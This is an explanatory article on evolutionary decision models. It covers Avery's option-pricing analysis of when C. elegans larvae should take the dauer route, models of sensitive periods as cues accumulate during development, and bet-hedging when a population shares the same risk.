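Here $v$ is the value of an L3 in whichever environment the larva meets. The last term is the value of the option to become a dauer, which is 0 in case A, ½ in case B and ⅓ in case C. In this version, the mean and standard deviation of an L3's value together determine the best choice. With more than two environments, the best choice depends on how often, and by how much, an L3 would be worth less than a dauer.

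If an L3 is worth 1 dauer on average and the bad environment occurs with probability $1-p$, the option is worth $1-p$. With a 7-hour delay, the L2d is better if the chance of the good environment is below 66 per cent. Case C is just above this limit, so the L2 is better by less than 0.01 dauers.

Real worms can have equal prospects on average but face very different risks. Avery describes an L1 in a rotting apple where the food will run out in two or three days. It will almost certainly have time to grow up and breed, so it has little use for the option of becoming a dauer. Another L1 has hatched where the food is already gone. It has one chance in 1,000 of finding a new apple, but if it does, it can expect to leave 1,000 fertile adults. Both larvae have the same average value, one adult, but the L2d form is worth more to the starving one.

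### Pricing the option

Conditions in nature can change by any amount, so Avery looked for a more realistic version in finance. He had already compared a growing larva to a share. A dauer is then like cash, because its value hardly depends on conditions. An L2d is like cash plus a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy a share at a fixed price, which here is one dauer.

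The economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for such options in 1973. It assumes that a share's price follows a geometric Brownian motion, in which the logarithm of the price wanders at random. Avery makes the same assumption about environment quality $q$, which in this version is the value of a new L3 in dauers. If the L2d moult is a time $\tau$ away, quality at the moult will be

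$$q_T = q\,e^{sZ - s^2/2}, \qquad s = \sigma\sqrt{\tau}.$$

Here $Z$ is drawn from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The volatility $\sigma$ measures how fast conditions change, and $s$ measures how much they are likely to change before the moult. If $s = 0.5$, for example, quality typically rises or falls by a factor of about 1.6. The term $-s^2/2$ keeps the average of $q_T$ equal to $q$, as the martingale property requires.

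At the moult, the larva will be worth 1 as a dauer or $q_T$ as an L3, whichever is higher. To find the average, one separates the two outcomes. The dauer is better if $q_T < 1$, which means that $Z$ is below

$$z_0 = \frac{s^2 - 2\ln q}{2s}.$$

The probability of this is $\Phi(z_0)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal number falls below $z$. Each of these larvae is worth 1, so together they contribute $\Phi(z_0)$ to the average. The others become L3s, and their contribution is the integral of $q_T$ over all values of $Z$ above $z_0$:

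$$\int_{z_0}^{\infty} q\,e^{sz - s^2/2}\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = q\int_{z_0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-(z-s)^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = q\,\Phi(s - z_0).$$

The first step combines the exponents into a single square, which leaves a bell curve centred on $s$ instead of 0. Adding the two contributions gives the value of an L2d that reaches the moult:

$$E[\max(1, q_T)] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2 - 2\ln q}{2s}\right) + q\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2 + 2\ln q}{2s}\right).$$

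For $q = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, both terms equal $\Phi(0.25) = 0.599$, so the total is 1.20. About 60 per cent of the larvae become dauers. The remaining 40 per cent become L3s worth 1.49 each on average and contribute the other 0.599.

This formula leaves out the greater risk of dying during the longer stage. With the same survival chances as before, 0.51 for a 16-hour L2d and 0.68 for an L2, the values at $q = 1$ are as follows.

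| $s$ | Typical change in quality | L2d at the moult | L2d when choosing | L2 when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 1.68 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.00 | 1.02 | 0.68 |

At this quality, the L2d is better if conditions typically change by a factor of more than about 2.4 before the moult. In better environments, the L2d is worthwhile only if there is more uncertainty. The quality above which the L2 is better rises from 0.75 if nothing will change to 0.82 if $s = 0.5$, 1.06 if $s = 1$, and 2.9 if uncertainty has no limit.

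### Uneven growth and early commitment

A financial option has a fixed expiry date, but a worm that finds little food takes longer to reach its next moult and may never get there. To allow for this, Avery combines the worm's developmental age and condition into one number, $a$, which changes at random. On average $a$ falls at a rate $\alpha$, because most worms fare worse as time passes, but random changes of size $\nu$ carry some worms up to the next stage. Worms do not become younger, so a fall in $a$ means that the worm is losing reserves or suffering damage.

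The value of a larva committed to growth is $q$ multiplied by a function $f(a)$ of its age and condition. Since reproductive value has no expected change, the average effect of the downward drift must cancel the average effect of the random changes:

$$-\alpha f'(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu^2 f''(a) = 0.$$

A worm infinitely far from adulthood must have zero value, and the only solutions that meet this condition are multiples of $e^{\lambda a}$, with $\lambda = 2\alpha/\nu^2$. So the chance of advancing from $a$ to a later age $A$ is $e^{-\lambda(A-a)}$, the same rule as before, but individual worms now take different amounts of time to make the same progress.

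An L2d follows the same rule at a slower pace. Avery multiplies both $\alpha$ and $\nu$ by $\delta = 0.54$, the ratio of the 8.8 hours that an L2 needs under ideal conditions to the 16.4 hours that an L2d may need. Because an L2d can still take either route, its value $v(a,q)$ does not separate into a part for age and a part for quality. It satisfies a similar equation with another term for random changes in quality:

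$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2q^2\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial q^2} - \alpha\delta\frac{\partial v}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu^2\delta^2\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial a^2} = 0.$$

At the moult, the value is that of a new dauer or a new L3, whichever is higher. The equation then gives the values at all earlier ages. Avery found no exact formula for the solution and calculated it numerically.

A larva can also give up the dauer option before the moult. If conditions become good, an L2d saves time by switching to ordinary growth. Golden and Riddle found in 1984 that L2d larvae moved to good conditions straight after the L1 moult took only two or three hours longer than L2s. Schaedel and colleagues also showed, using three-hour pulses, that an L2d can commit to reproductive growth well before it moults.

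Early commitment makes the L2d more valuable. Suppose that in case C, larvae in the good environment find out soon enough to switch and reach the moult in 12 hours instead of 16. When the larva chooses its form, the L2d is then worth 0.77 dauers and the L2 is worth 0.68, so the two are no longer tied.

Avery compares three versions, two of them named after types of financial option. In the European version, the larva has to wait until the moult to switch, so it always has the full delay. In the American version, it can switch at any time. An L2d could then switch immediately and lose nothing, so becoming an L2 would never be the better choice. His main results come from a hybrid version, in which the larva must grow as an L2d for about 7 hours before it can switch. In that time, it progresses as far as an L2 does in just under 4 hours. If it then switches, it needs another 5 hours to finish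 the stage. The total is 12 hours, 3.2 more than an L2 takes.

Avery calculates the values by backward induction from the moult, in small steps of developmental age. At each step after the first 7 hours, the larva's value is the higher of two values, that of remaining an L2d and that of switching. The hybrid version assumes that a larva can switch as soon as it decides to. If switching took a few hours, the larva would have to decide earlier, with less information, and the L2d would be worth less. Avery chose the version that makes the L2d more valuable partly because he wanted an upper limit on the value of using uncertainty.

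### How good conditions must be to commit

Avery uses the hybrid version to find, for each of four levels of uncertainty, the quality at which the two forms are equally valuable. He measures uncertainty as $e^s - 1$, with $s$ calculated for a typical L2d stage, so a value of 0.5 means that quality typically changes by a factor of 1.5.

| Uncertainty | Typical change in quality | L2 is better if quality is above |
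|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.3 dauers |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 0.45 dauers |
| 2 | 3-fold | 0.97 dauers |
| No limit | No limit | 2.4 dauers |

These thresholds are lower than those from the simpler formula mainly because the hybrid version measures value in mature dauers. A newly formed dauer needs another 15.9 hours to mature, so at its moult it is worth $e^{-15.9\lambda} = 0.51$ mature dauers. A new L3 is worth $1.24q$, because it becomes an L4 about five hours sooner than a mature dauer does.

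With these units, the highest and lowest thresholds need only three values, all calculated at the moment when the larva chooses its form:

- An L2 is worth $1.24q \times e^{-8.8\lambda} = 0.856q$.
- An L2d that is certain to become a dauer is worth $0.51 \times e^{-16.4\lambda} = 0.258$.
- An L2d that is certain to switch as early as possible is worth $1.24q \times e^{-12\lambda} = 0.748q$.

If the future is certain, the larva already knows which route an L2d would take. Switching early is always worse than becoming an L2 in the first place, so the only reason to become an L2d is to become a dauer. Becoming an L2 is better if $0.856q > 0.258$, which gives the threshold of 0.3 for $q$.

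As uncertainty grows without limit, an L2d's value approaches the sum of its two routes, $0.258 + 0.748q$. Each larva can take only one route, but the sum is correct as an average. An L3's value can't fall below zero, so when uncertainty is extreme and the average stays at $q$, nearly all of that average must come from very rare larvae with enormous success. Those few switch to reproductive growth and almost all the others become dauers, so the average includes nearly the full value of both routes. The L2 is better only if $0.856q$ exceeds the sum, which requires $q$ above 2.4.

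Avery points out that the thresholds of 0.3 and 2.4 do not depend on exactly how conditions vary. The two thresholds between them depend on how often moderate changes occur and on when the larva finds out about them.

This does not mean that larvae do better in unpredictable places. An L2's value depends only on $q$, because $q$ is an average that already includes the risk of disaster. Two environments can have the same $q$ only if the more uncertain one has better good outcomes to offset its worse bad ones. An L2d benefits fully from the good outcomes, apart from the delay, and can avoid the worst of the bad ones.

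Economists have found the same pattern in other decisions that are hard to reverse. *What a Difference a Stochastic Process Makes* describes work by Saphores on when a farmer should spray a crop with pesticide. If future pest numbers are more uncertain, the farmer should wait for a denser infestation before spraying, because the pests are more likely to decline on their own.

### What a worm loses by ignoring uncertainty

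The best threshold varies eightfold with uncertainty, but that range doesn't measure how much a worm loses by using a single threshold. To estimate the loss, Avery imagines that half of the larvae face no uncertainty about the future and half face unlimited uncertainty. "Smart" worms respond to both quality and uncertainty, while "Dumb" worms respond only to quality.

A Smart worm uses a threshold of 0.3 if the future is certain and 2.4 if it is not. A Dumb worm has to choose the form that is better on average. If it becomes an L2d when the future is certain, it can still limit its losses later by switching to reproductive growth. It does so if $0.748q$ is more than 0.258, which means that quality is above 0.34. Its average value as an L2d is then

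$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.748q) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.258 + 0.748q) = 0.748q + 0.129.$$

This equals the value of an L2, $0.856q$, when $q$ is 1.2, so 1.2 is the Dumb worm's best threshold. The table below gives the values of both kinds of worm, measured in mature dauers. The losses are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Quality | Smart worm, certain future | Smart worm, uncertain future | Dumb worm | Smart worm's value | Dumb worm's value | Loss |
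|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | L2d | L2d | L2d | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0 |
| 0.5 | L2 | L2d | L2d | 0.530 | 0.503 | 5.1% |
| 1.0 | L2 | L2d | L2d | 0.931 | 0.877 | 5.8% |
| 1.2 | L2 | L2d | Either | 1.091 | 1.027 | 5.9% |
| 2.0 | L2 | L2d | L2 | 1.733 | 1.712 | 1.2% |
| 3.0 | L2 | L2 | L2 | 2.568 | 2.568 | 0 |

In very poor or very good environments, ignoring uncertainty causes no loss because the same form is always best. Between qualities of 0.3 and 1.2, the Dumb worm becomes an L2d even when the future is certain and it should become an L2. Between 1.2 and 2.4, it makes the opposite mistake and becomes an L2 when the future is uncertain. The loss peaks at 5.9 per cent, at the quality where the two mistakes are equally harmful. Avery describes the maximum as just over 5 per cent.

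Even the peak loss is small because the L2d can partly correct its mistake. A worm that becomes an L2d unnecessarily but switches as soon as it can loses only 3.2 hours. With an equal mix of certain and uncertain futures, the peak loss depends only on this minimum delay and the failure rate. Avery's estimates of the failure rate range from 0.027 to 0.068 per hour, so the peak loss would be between 4.0 and 8.9 per cent.

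Avery regards his figure as an upper bound because the comparison uses the two most extreme levels of uncertainty and makes both common. With less extreme levels, the L2d's value would vary less between environments, so knowing the level would be less useful. If uncertainty never varied, knowing it would have no benefit, since the worm could evolve with the right threshold built in.

But this reasoning holds only for an equal mix of the two extremes. An equal mix gives the largest loss in dauers, though not the largest percentage loss. If only a quarter of larvae face the uncertain future, the Dumb worm's threshold falls to 0.6 and its peak loss rises to 8.6 per cent. If one in seven do, the peak loss is 9.7 per cent, the highest for any mix, at a quality of 0.34. The loss in dauers is smaller in both cases, but it is a larger share of the worms' value because they are worth less in these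 poorer environments.

The effect on evolution also depends on how often worms meet conditions in which uncertainty matters. If a lineage gains a 5 per cent advantage once every ten generations, its average advantage is 0.5 per cent per generation, which Avery thinks could well drive evolution. If it gains that advantage only once in 1,000 generations, the average is 0.005 per cent. He found almost no information on how much uncertainty varies in the wild, or on how often worms meet environments of middling quality.

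### Weaknesses of the model

In a geometric Brownian motion, quality can rise or fall without limit. In reality, a very good place will probably get worse and a very bad one will probably improve. Avery suggests using an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process instead, in which random changes are combined with a pull back towards an average. The two processes behave alike over short periods, so he considers geometric Brownian motion reasonable if conditions take longer than the L2d stage to return to normal. Otherwise, the model exaggerates how far conditions can drift before the larva has to decide.

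The model also treats growth and environment quality as independent, although worms probably grow faster in good conditions. This could distort its estimate of how much value a larva loses by delaying. If the failure rate in good environments were half of Avery's estimate, a 7-hour delay there would reduce a larva's value by 14 per cent instead of 25. An L2d would then lose less where rapid growth is most valuable. Avery tried linking the two random motions directly, but this gave absurd results because it tied quality to the worm's age and condition instead of to its rate of growth. He outlined a better version in which quality controls the growth rate. It would need a separate part for cues such as the smell of food, which can predict future conditions without affecting growth immediately. He did not develop it fully because the equations were harder to solve and he had no good way to estimate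 the extra parameters.

The model also simplifies some details of the dauer route. It lets an L2d avoid becoming a dauer until it moults, but the larvae that Schaedel and colleagues kept in pheromone had lost this ability about halfway through the stage. Having less time to respond to new information would make the L2d less valuable at moderate uncertainty. The thresholds of 0.3 and 2.4 would stay the same, since they depend only on the times needed to become a dauer or to switch as early as possible. The model also gives every mature dauer the same value, whereas *Pre-dauer starvation rapidly and reversibly reduces niche proliferative signaling* cites several studies in which worms' reproduction after the dauer stage depended on the conditions that had caused them to become dauers.

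Finally, worms on the same apple run out of food together, which violates Avery's assumption that their luck is independent. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues explain that when a whole lineage shares such risks, its long-term growth rate is a better measure of success than the average outcome. It may then be better for some worms to become L2s and others L2d larvae.

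## Development in steps while cues accumulate

A *C. elegans* larva chooses between whole forms, but many other animals build their bodies gradually while still learning about their surroundings. When they detect chemicals from predators, *Daphnia* water fleas grow armour and tadpoles grow deeper tails. Such an animal makes a small developmental decision at every step, using a new, imperfect cue and all the earlier ones. If it cannot undo what it has built, it carries its early mistakes into adulthood.

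The same experience can then have different effects at different ages. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019), in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, define a sensitive period as a time when an experience shapes a trait more than it does at other times. Biologists call it a critical period if the experience has no effect afterwards. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* explains that modellers give the animal cues at two or more ages and work out whether the best rule relies more on some cues than on others. They do not assume that sensitive periods exist.

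### The body so far and the belief so far

In these models, the state consists of what the animal has already built and what it believes about its surroundings. Suppose that a larva has one step of growth left, and that 60 per cent of larvae with the same history of cues are in dangerous places. In a dangerous place, a first unit of armour raises the larva's reproductive value by the equivalent of 4 newborns, and a second raises it by 1. In a safe place, each unit lowers it by 2. On average, a larva without armour gains 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6 by growing one unit, while a larva with the same belief that already has one unit would lose 0.2 by growing another.

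Bayes' rule gives the belief. If both kinds of place are equally common and each cue is 70 per cent accurate, the belief changes as follows.

| Cues so far | Chance that the place is dangerous | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | |
| One "dangerous" | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Two "dangerous" | 0.84 | +0.14 |
| Three "dangerous" | 0.93 | +0.08 |
| Three "dangerous", then one "safe" | 0.84 | −0.08 |

The first cue makes one kind of place more likely than the other. After three cues of danger, one cue of safety hardly matters, because danger is still much more likely than safety.

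Early and late cues are equally good evidence. Each "dangerous" cue multiplies the odds of danger by 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33, and each "safe" cue divides them by the same number, so the animal's final belief depends on how many cues of each kind it has had, not on their order. Early cues still affect the body more because the animal starts building before the later ones arrive.

To see how much more, suppose that an animal grows in three steps. At each step it gets a cue and then adds one unit of armour, which suits dangerous places, or one unit of ornament, which suits safe ones. Each unit adds 1 to the adult's value if it suits the place and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. The best rule is to build for whichever place is more likely at the time. If the two are equally likely, the animal can choose at random. The table shows how much armour the animal gains, on average, if one cue changes from "safe"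 to "dangerous" and the other two stay the same.

| Cue that changes | Extra armour if the animal builds at every step | Extra armour if it could build everything at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.92 | 1.26 |
| Second | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| Third | 0.42 | 1.26 |

The first cue can affect all three units, but the third can affect only one. When the first two cues agree, as they do in 58 per cent of animals, the third has no effect. An animal that could wait for all three cues and grow its whole body at once would be equally sensitive to each.

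### Stable places and equally accurate cues

*Balancing sampling and specialization* (Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2011) presents an early model of this kind, in which an animal either samples a cue or builds its body at each step. Development lasts a fixed number of steps, and success depends on how well the finished body matches the environment, according to the review *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* (Fawcett and Frankenhuis, 2015). The best rule is to sample first and build afterwards, which produces an early sensitive period. Some animals still develop the wrong body, even though their environment never changes. In the three-step example, the cues as a whole indicate the wrong environment for 22 per cent of animals.

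In Panchanathan and Frankenhuis's 2016 model, the animal no longer has to choose between sampling a cue and building, because it gets a cue at every step and can build in the same step. Sensitivity was still highest at the start, and it fell quickly if the cues were reliable. In both models, animals whose cues agreed stopped responding sooner than animals whose cues conflicted. Animals that follow the same rule can therefore stay sensitive for different lengths of time because they happen to get different cues.

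### Cues whose accuracy changes with age

Cues may become more accurate as an animal grows. For example, a young male's size relative to his rivals predicts his adult fighting ability better once they are all nearly full-grown. This could make late cues more important, because a 95 per cent accurate cue multiplies the odds by 19 and a 55 per cent accurate cue by only 1.22, so one of the better cues outweighs 14 of the worse ones.

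In *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021) modelled animals that grew irreversibly over 20 steps in environments that never changed. The accuracy of the cues rose steadily from 55 to 95 per cent, fell steadily from 95 to 55, or rose until halfway and then fell. To measure sensitivity, the researchers simulated 10,000 pairs of identical twins who received the same cues up to a certain step and opposite cues from then on, and compared the twins' bodies at the end of growth.

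The timing of the sensitive period depended on how Walasek and colleagues compared the twins. The total difference between adult twins was always greatest if they separated early. The researchers then divided this difference by the largest difference the twins could still have developed after separating. By this measure, sensitivity peaked around the middle of development if the accuracy of the cues rose, whether or not it fell again later. If accuracy fell from the start, both measures gave an early sensitive period.

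Suppose that twins separated at birth differ as adults by 60 per cent of the maximum, and twins separated halfway differ by 40 per cent. Later separation has a smaller effect. But if only half the growth remains at that point, the twins separated later develop 80 per cent of the difference still possible, so they are more sensitive by the second measure.

Neither comparison quite fits the definition of a sensitive period, because twins that separate earlier also get opposite cues for longer. Walasek and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, in which they separated twins for the same number of steps at different ages. When cues became more accurate with age, the lasting effect of a short separation tended to increase towards the end of development. Improving cues can therefore make late experience matter more.

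The best rule did not always follow the accuracy of the cues. When accuracy rose throughout development, the second measure peaked halfway through, well before the cues were most accurate. By then, some animals had already received enough agreeing cues to become confident.

### Places that change during growth

If a place can change while the animal is growing, old cues go out of date. Suppose the place switches between dangerous and safe with probability 0.4 at each step, and cues are again 70 per cent accurate. After three "dangerous" cues in a row, the chance of danger is only 0.74. A "safe" cue at the next step outweighs all three and lowers the chance to 0.34. In a place that never changes, the chance after the same four cues would be 0.84.

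*Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2022) models how a changing environment affects the best rule for development. Animals in the model grew for 10 steps and then lived as adults for 1, 5 or 20 periods, during which the environment kept changing but their bodies did not. The researchers also varied how accurate the cues were, how fast the environment changed, and whether its two states were equally common.

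| Environment | Accuracy of cues and length of adulthood | When cues matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Changes often | Most cases in which cues have any effect | Near the end |
| Changes rarely, both states equally common | 75% accurate | From the start, with a decline near the end |
| Changes rarely, both states equally common | 55% accurate | Equally throughout |
| Changes rarely, one state more common | 75% accurate, 1 adult period | Halfway |
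| Changes rarely, one state more common | 75% accurate, 5 adult periods | Near the end |
| Changes rarely, one state more common | 95% accurate, 5 adult periods | Halfway |
| Changes rarely, one state more common | 95% accurate, 1 adult period | In the last step, with a smaller peak halfway |
| One state more common | 55% accurate, or 20 adult periods | Little or no effect at any age |

In the cases in the last row, animals do best by developing mostly or entirely for the more common state. In all other cases they stay sensitive until the end of development, because the latest cue always adds information about the conditions they will meet as adults. Critical periods never appeared, although they do evolve in models with stable places.

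Walasek and colleagues compare their results with a 2014 model by Fischer, van Doorn and colleagues, *The evolution of age-dependent plasticity*, in which conditions also change during development. In that model, an animal starts with a form that suits the long-term mix of conditions and can take on any other form within a single step, but changing reduces its fitness. Sensitivity to cues mostly declined with age, though in some conditions it peaked shortly after the start because animals avoided this loss of fitness until they had more cues.

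This model did not produce the late peaks, perhaps partly because having the right form improves its animals' survival and reproduction at every age. In the 2022 model, having the right form matters only in adulthood, so cues just before adulthood are especially useful.

Some animals respond to late cues. In bulb mites, food in the final juvenile stages determines whether a male becomes a "fighter" or a "scrambler". Tadpoles of one tree frog adjusted their bodies to predators throughout development, although less at later stages. But these experiments did not vary both the rate of change and the accuracy of the cues, so they are weak tests of the model. A more recent experiment, *Developmental arcs of plasticity in whole movement repertoires of a clonal fish* (2025), followed fish in highly standardised conditions for a third of their development. It does not show whether their sensitivity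 rises again before they mature.

### When animals can undo their growth

Some animals can reverse earlier development. A freshwater snail that has thickened its shell against predators can thin it again, but it can reverse the change completely only if the predators disappear early in its development. *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* (Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis, 2025) adds this ability to the model with stable places and equally accurate cues. An animal can remove one unit per step in one version of the model, and everything it has built for one kind of place in a single step in the other.

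Removing one unit at a time brought almost no benefit in the main version of the model. If right and wrong units count equally, removing a wrong unit improves the payoff by 1, the same as adding a right one. An animal that can remove three wrong units at once gains 3, which is more than it could gain by building. The overall advantage was still small, but it was larger if a few wrong units did more harm than a few right ones did good.

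Even when animals could undo growth, their building decisions were most sensitive to cues at the start of development, much as in the 2016 model without undoing. One exception was when 90 per cent of places were of one kind and cues were only 55 per cent accurate. The best rule then ignored the cues, because an animal would need 11 more contrary cues than agreeing ones to judge the rarer kind of place more likely. Animals mostly removed units near the end of development, but when cues were reasonably accurate, those that arrived around the middle had the most influence on what they removed. An experimenter who looked for an immediate response to those cues could therefore miss their effect.

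### What the payoffs leave out

Most of these models use a payoff in adulthood in place of reproductive value. In the 2021 and 2025 models, this payoff depends only on how well the finished body matches the environment. In the 2022 model, it is the animal's total fertility over a fixed number of adult periods. None of the three models includes deaths.

Such a payoff leads to the same rule as reproductive value if two conditions hold. The payoff must be proportional to the adult's reproductive value, with the same ratio in every kind of place. The animal's choices must also not affect its chance of reaching adulthood or, unless the population is stationary, the age at which it does so. A constant risk of death, the same for all young animals, then does not change the rule, because it reduces every value in the same proportion.

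The first condition fails if adults leave more descendants in one kind of place than in the other. In the 2021 model, a perfectly matched adult does equally well in both. Suppose instead that each right unit adds 3 in a rich place and 1 in a poor one, that each wrong unit subtracts the same amount, and that the chance of being in a rich place is 40 per cent. Building a unit for the rich place is then worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on average, and building one for the poor place is worth −0.6, so the animal should build for the rich place even though it is less likely.

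The payoffs also have an arbitrary zero. An animal with more wrong units than right ones can have a negative payoff, although it cannot leave a negative number of descendants. The choice of zero doesn't matter if all animals survive equally well, but it does if their choices affect survival, because zero must then be the value of a dead animal. Suppose one rule gives a payoff of 2 with a 90 per cent chance of reaching adulthood, and another gives 4 with a 50 per cent chance. The second has the higher expected payoff, 2.0 against 1.8. If every adult's payoff is 10 higher, the first does, with 10.8 against 7.0.

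Adult deaths can also reverse a choice. In one setting of the 2022 model, a place in the rarer state switches to the more common one with probability 0.15 per step and switches back with probability 0.05. Suppose an animal at its last step of growth is certain that its place is in the rarer state. Over 20 adult periods it can expect 8 in the rarer state and 12 in the more common one, so it should ignore what it knows and build for the more common state. But if a fifth of adults die after each period, it can expect 2.9 periods in the rarer state and only 2.0 in the other, so it should build for the rarer state. The prediction that long-lived animals ignore their cues therefore depends on how many adults survive to old age.

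### When food is also information

In *Adaptive Use of Information during Growth Can Explain Long-Term Effects*, English, Fawcett and colleagues (2016) maximised expected reproductive value directly. In their model, a young animal decides at each step whether to mature or keep growing. If it keeps growing, it also chooses how much of the step to spend looking for food. Its reproductive value is zero if it dies before maturing, and otherwise depends on its size and where it lives.

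Finding food adds one unit to the animal's size and is also a cue to whether the place is rich or poor. An animal that searches for a whole step finds food with probability 0.6 in a rich place and 0.4 in a poor one, so its first meal raises the chance that it is in a rich place from 0.50 to 0.60. Searching also raises the risk of death. In the main version, the risk per step is 1 per cent for an animal that does not search. With full effort, it is 2 per cent in a rich place and 3 per cent in a poor one.

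The animals could respond to experience at any age until they matured, without a direct penalty, but information was most valuable early in life, when experience also had the strongest effect on foraging effort. Animals began life uncertain and gradually learned where they were. If the danger of searching was the same everywhere, the best foraging effort hardly varied, so information had little value for setting it at any age.

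English and colleagues then changed the food supply for 10 steps at different ages, using 10,000 simulated animals each time. Scarcity delayed maturity, and more so if it came early. Abundant food brought maturity forward. In poor places it also had a stronger effect early in life, but in rich places its timing made no difference, probably because the animals were already searching as hard as they could.

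Later experience can have a larger effect on age at maturity than early experience. In another version of the model, where rich places are more dangerous than poor ones, experiences that matched the place, such as scarcity in a poor one, had more effect later in life. Mismatched experiences, such as plenty in a poor place or scarcity in a rich one, had more effect early in life.

### Visible differences and reproductive value

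Early experience changed the age at maturity but had little effect on reproductive success. In poor places, English and colleagues detected no effect of temporary scarcity or plenty on success. In rich places, scarcity reduced success and plenty increased it, but the size of each effect was about the same whatever the animal's age at the time. The animals compensated by changing how hard they searched and when they matured.

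In the model, very different lives can have nearly the same value. If an animal in a poor place spends a proportion $a$ of each step searching, it finds food with probability $0.4a$ and dies with probability $0.01(1 + 2a^2)$. The table covers animals that must grow by 30 units before they mature.

| Proportion of time spent searching | Average steps taken by survivors | Proportion that survive |
|---|---|---|
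| 0.5 | 142 | 11.1% |
| 0.7 | 102 | 12.4% |
| 1.0 | 72 | 10.7% |

Animals that search half the time take about twice as long to grow as those that search all the time, but slightly more of them survive. If all of them mature at the same size and the population is stationary, the two groups have almost the same reproductive value at birth, so late maturity is not a sign of failure.

A biologist therefore cannot infer a loss of reproductive value from a visible difference in growth. English and colleagues apply this reasoning to the effects of early life on human disease. Researchers often call these effects maladaptive, but an effect on health does not necessarily change reproductive success.

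The opposite inference, that an undetected difference does not matter to selection, is also unsafe. If 11 per cent of 10,000 simulated animals survive, chance alone makes that proportion vary by about 3 per cent of its value from one run to the next. Smaller differences could easily go undetected, yet Avery considered an average advantage of 0.5 per cent per generation enough to drive evolution.

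Age at maturity also matters more in a growing population. The animals that search half the time mature about 70 steps later than those that search all the time. If the population grows by 1 per cent per step, this delay halves the value of their offspring, and their reproductive value at birth is about half that of the animals that search all the time.

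## When the whole population shares the same luck

The calculations so far assume independent risk, also called demographic stochasticity, which strikes each animal separately. A rule with many carriers then achieves close to its average result every year, because the lucky carriers make up for the unlucky ones. Under shared risk, or environmental stochasticity, all the carriers can be unlucky together. For a herd of grazing animals, predation is mostly an independent risk and drought mostly a shared one. This example comes from Bergstrom and Lachmann's *The fitness value of information*, a forerunner of their 2010 paper of the same name with Donaldson-Matasci.

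Suppose a larva can either rest or commit to growth. A larva that commits leaves three descendants in a good year and none in a bad one, while a larva that rests leaves one in either. Good and bad years are equally likely. If each larva's year were good or bad independently of the others', 1,000 committed larvae would leave about 1,500 descendants and 1,000 resting larvae would leave 1,000, so all of them should commit.

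If all the larvae have the same good or bad year, 1,000 committed larvae leave either 3,000 descendants or none. The expected number is still 1,500, and it grows by half every year, reaching 57.7 descendants per founder after ten years. But a lineage that always commits has only one chance in 1,024 of avoiding a bad year for that long. The average comes entirely from that one case, in which each founder has 59,049 descendants. A lineage that always rests still has one descendant per founder after ten years, and it has almost certainly outlasted the lineage that always commits.

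### Long-run growth

The ordinary average is misleading here because growth multiplies. In *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, Frank (2011) compares two animals. One has two offspring, each of which has two, for four grandchildren. The other has three offspring, each of which has one, for three grandchildren. Both families average two offspring per generation, but the steadier one grows more. The right average for a product is the geometric mean, the constant factor that would give the same total if applied every generation. It is 2 for the steady family and √3, or about 1.73, for the other.

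Now let a fraction $x$ of a lineage commit each year while the rest of it rests. The lineage multiplies by $3x + (1-x) = 1+2x$ in a good year and by $1-x$ in a bad one. Over a long period, about half the years are good, so the logarithm of its size changes each year by an average of

$$r(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+2x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-x).$$

The slope of this function is zero at $x = 0.25$, where the lineage grows by a factor of about 1.06 a year.

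| Fraction that commits | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Average growth | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The best lineage has an average of 1.125, a quarter below the highest possible average of 1.5, but it has smaller losses in bad years. Biologists call this trade-off bet-hedging.

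Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, worked out the same problem for annual plants, whose seeds can germinate or lie dormant in the soil. Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, restate the simplest version. A seed that germinates yields $Y$ new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed survives the year with probability $V$. If a proportion $p$ of years are good, the best fraction to germinate is

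$$q^* = \frac{pY - V}{Y - V},$$

or zero if $p$ is below $V/Y$. With $Y = 3$, $V = 1$ and $p = ½$, this gives the larvae's 0.25. If good years yield a great many seeds, the best fraction is close to $p$ itself.

### Partly shared risk

Most risks are partly shared. Suppose a lineage spreads evenly every year over several places, each with its own good and bad years.

| Number of places | Best fraction to commit | Long-run growth per year |
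|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.06 |
| 2 | 46% | 1.12 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 1.41 |
| No limit | 100% | 1.50 |

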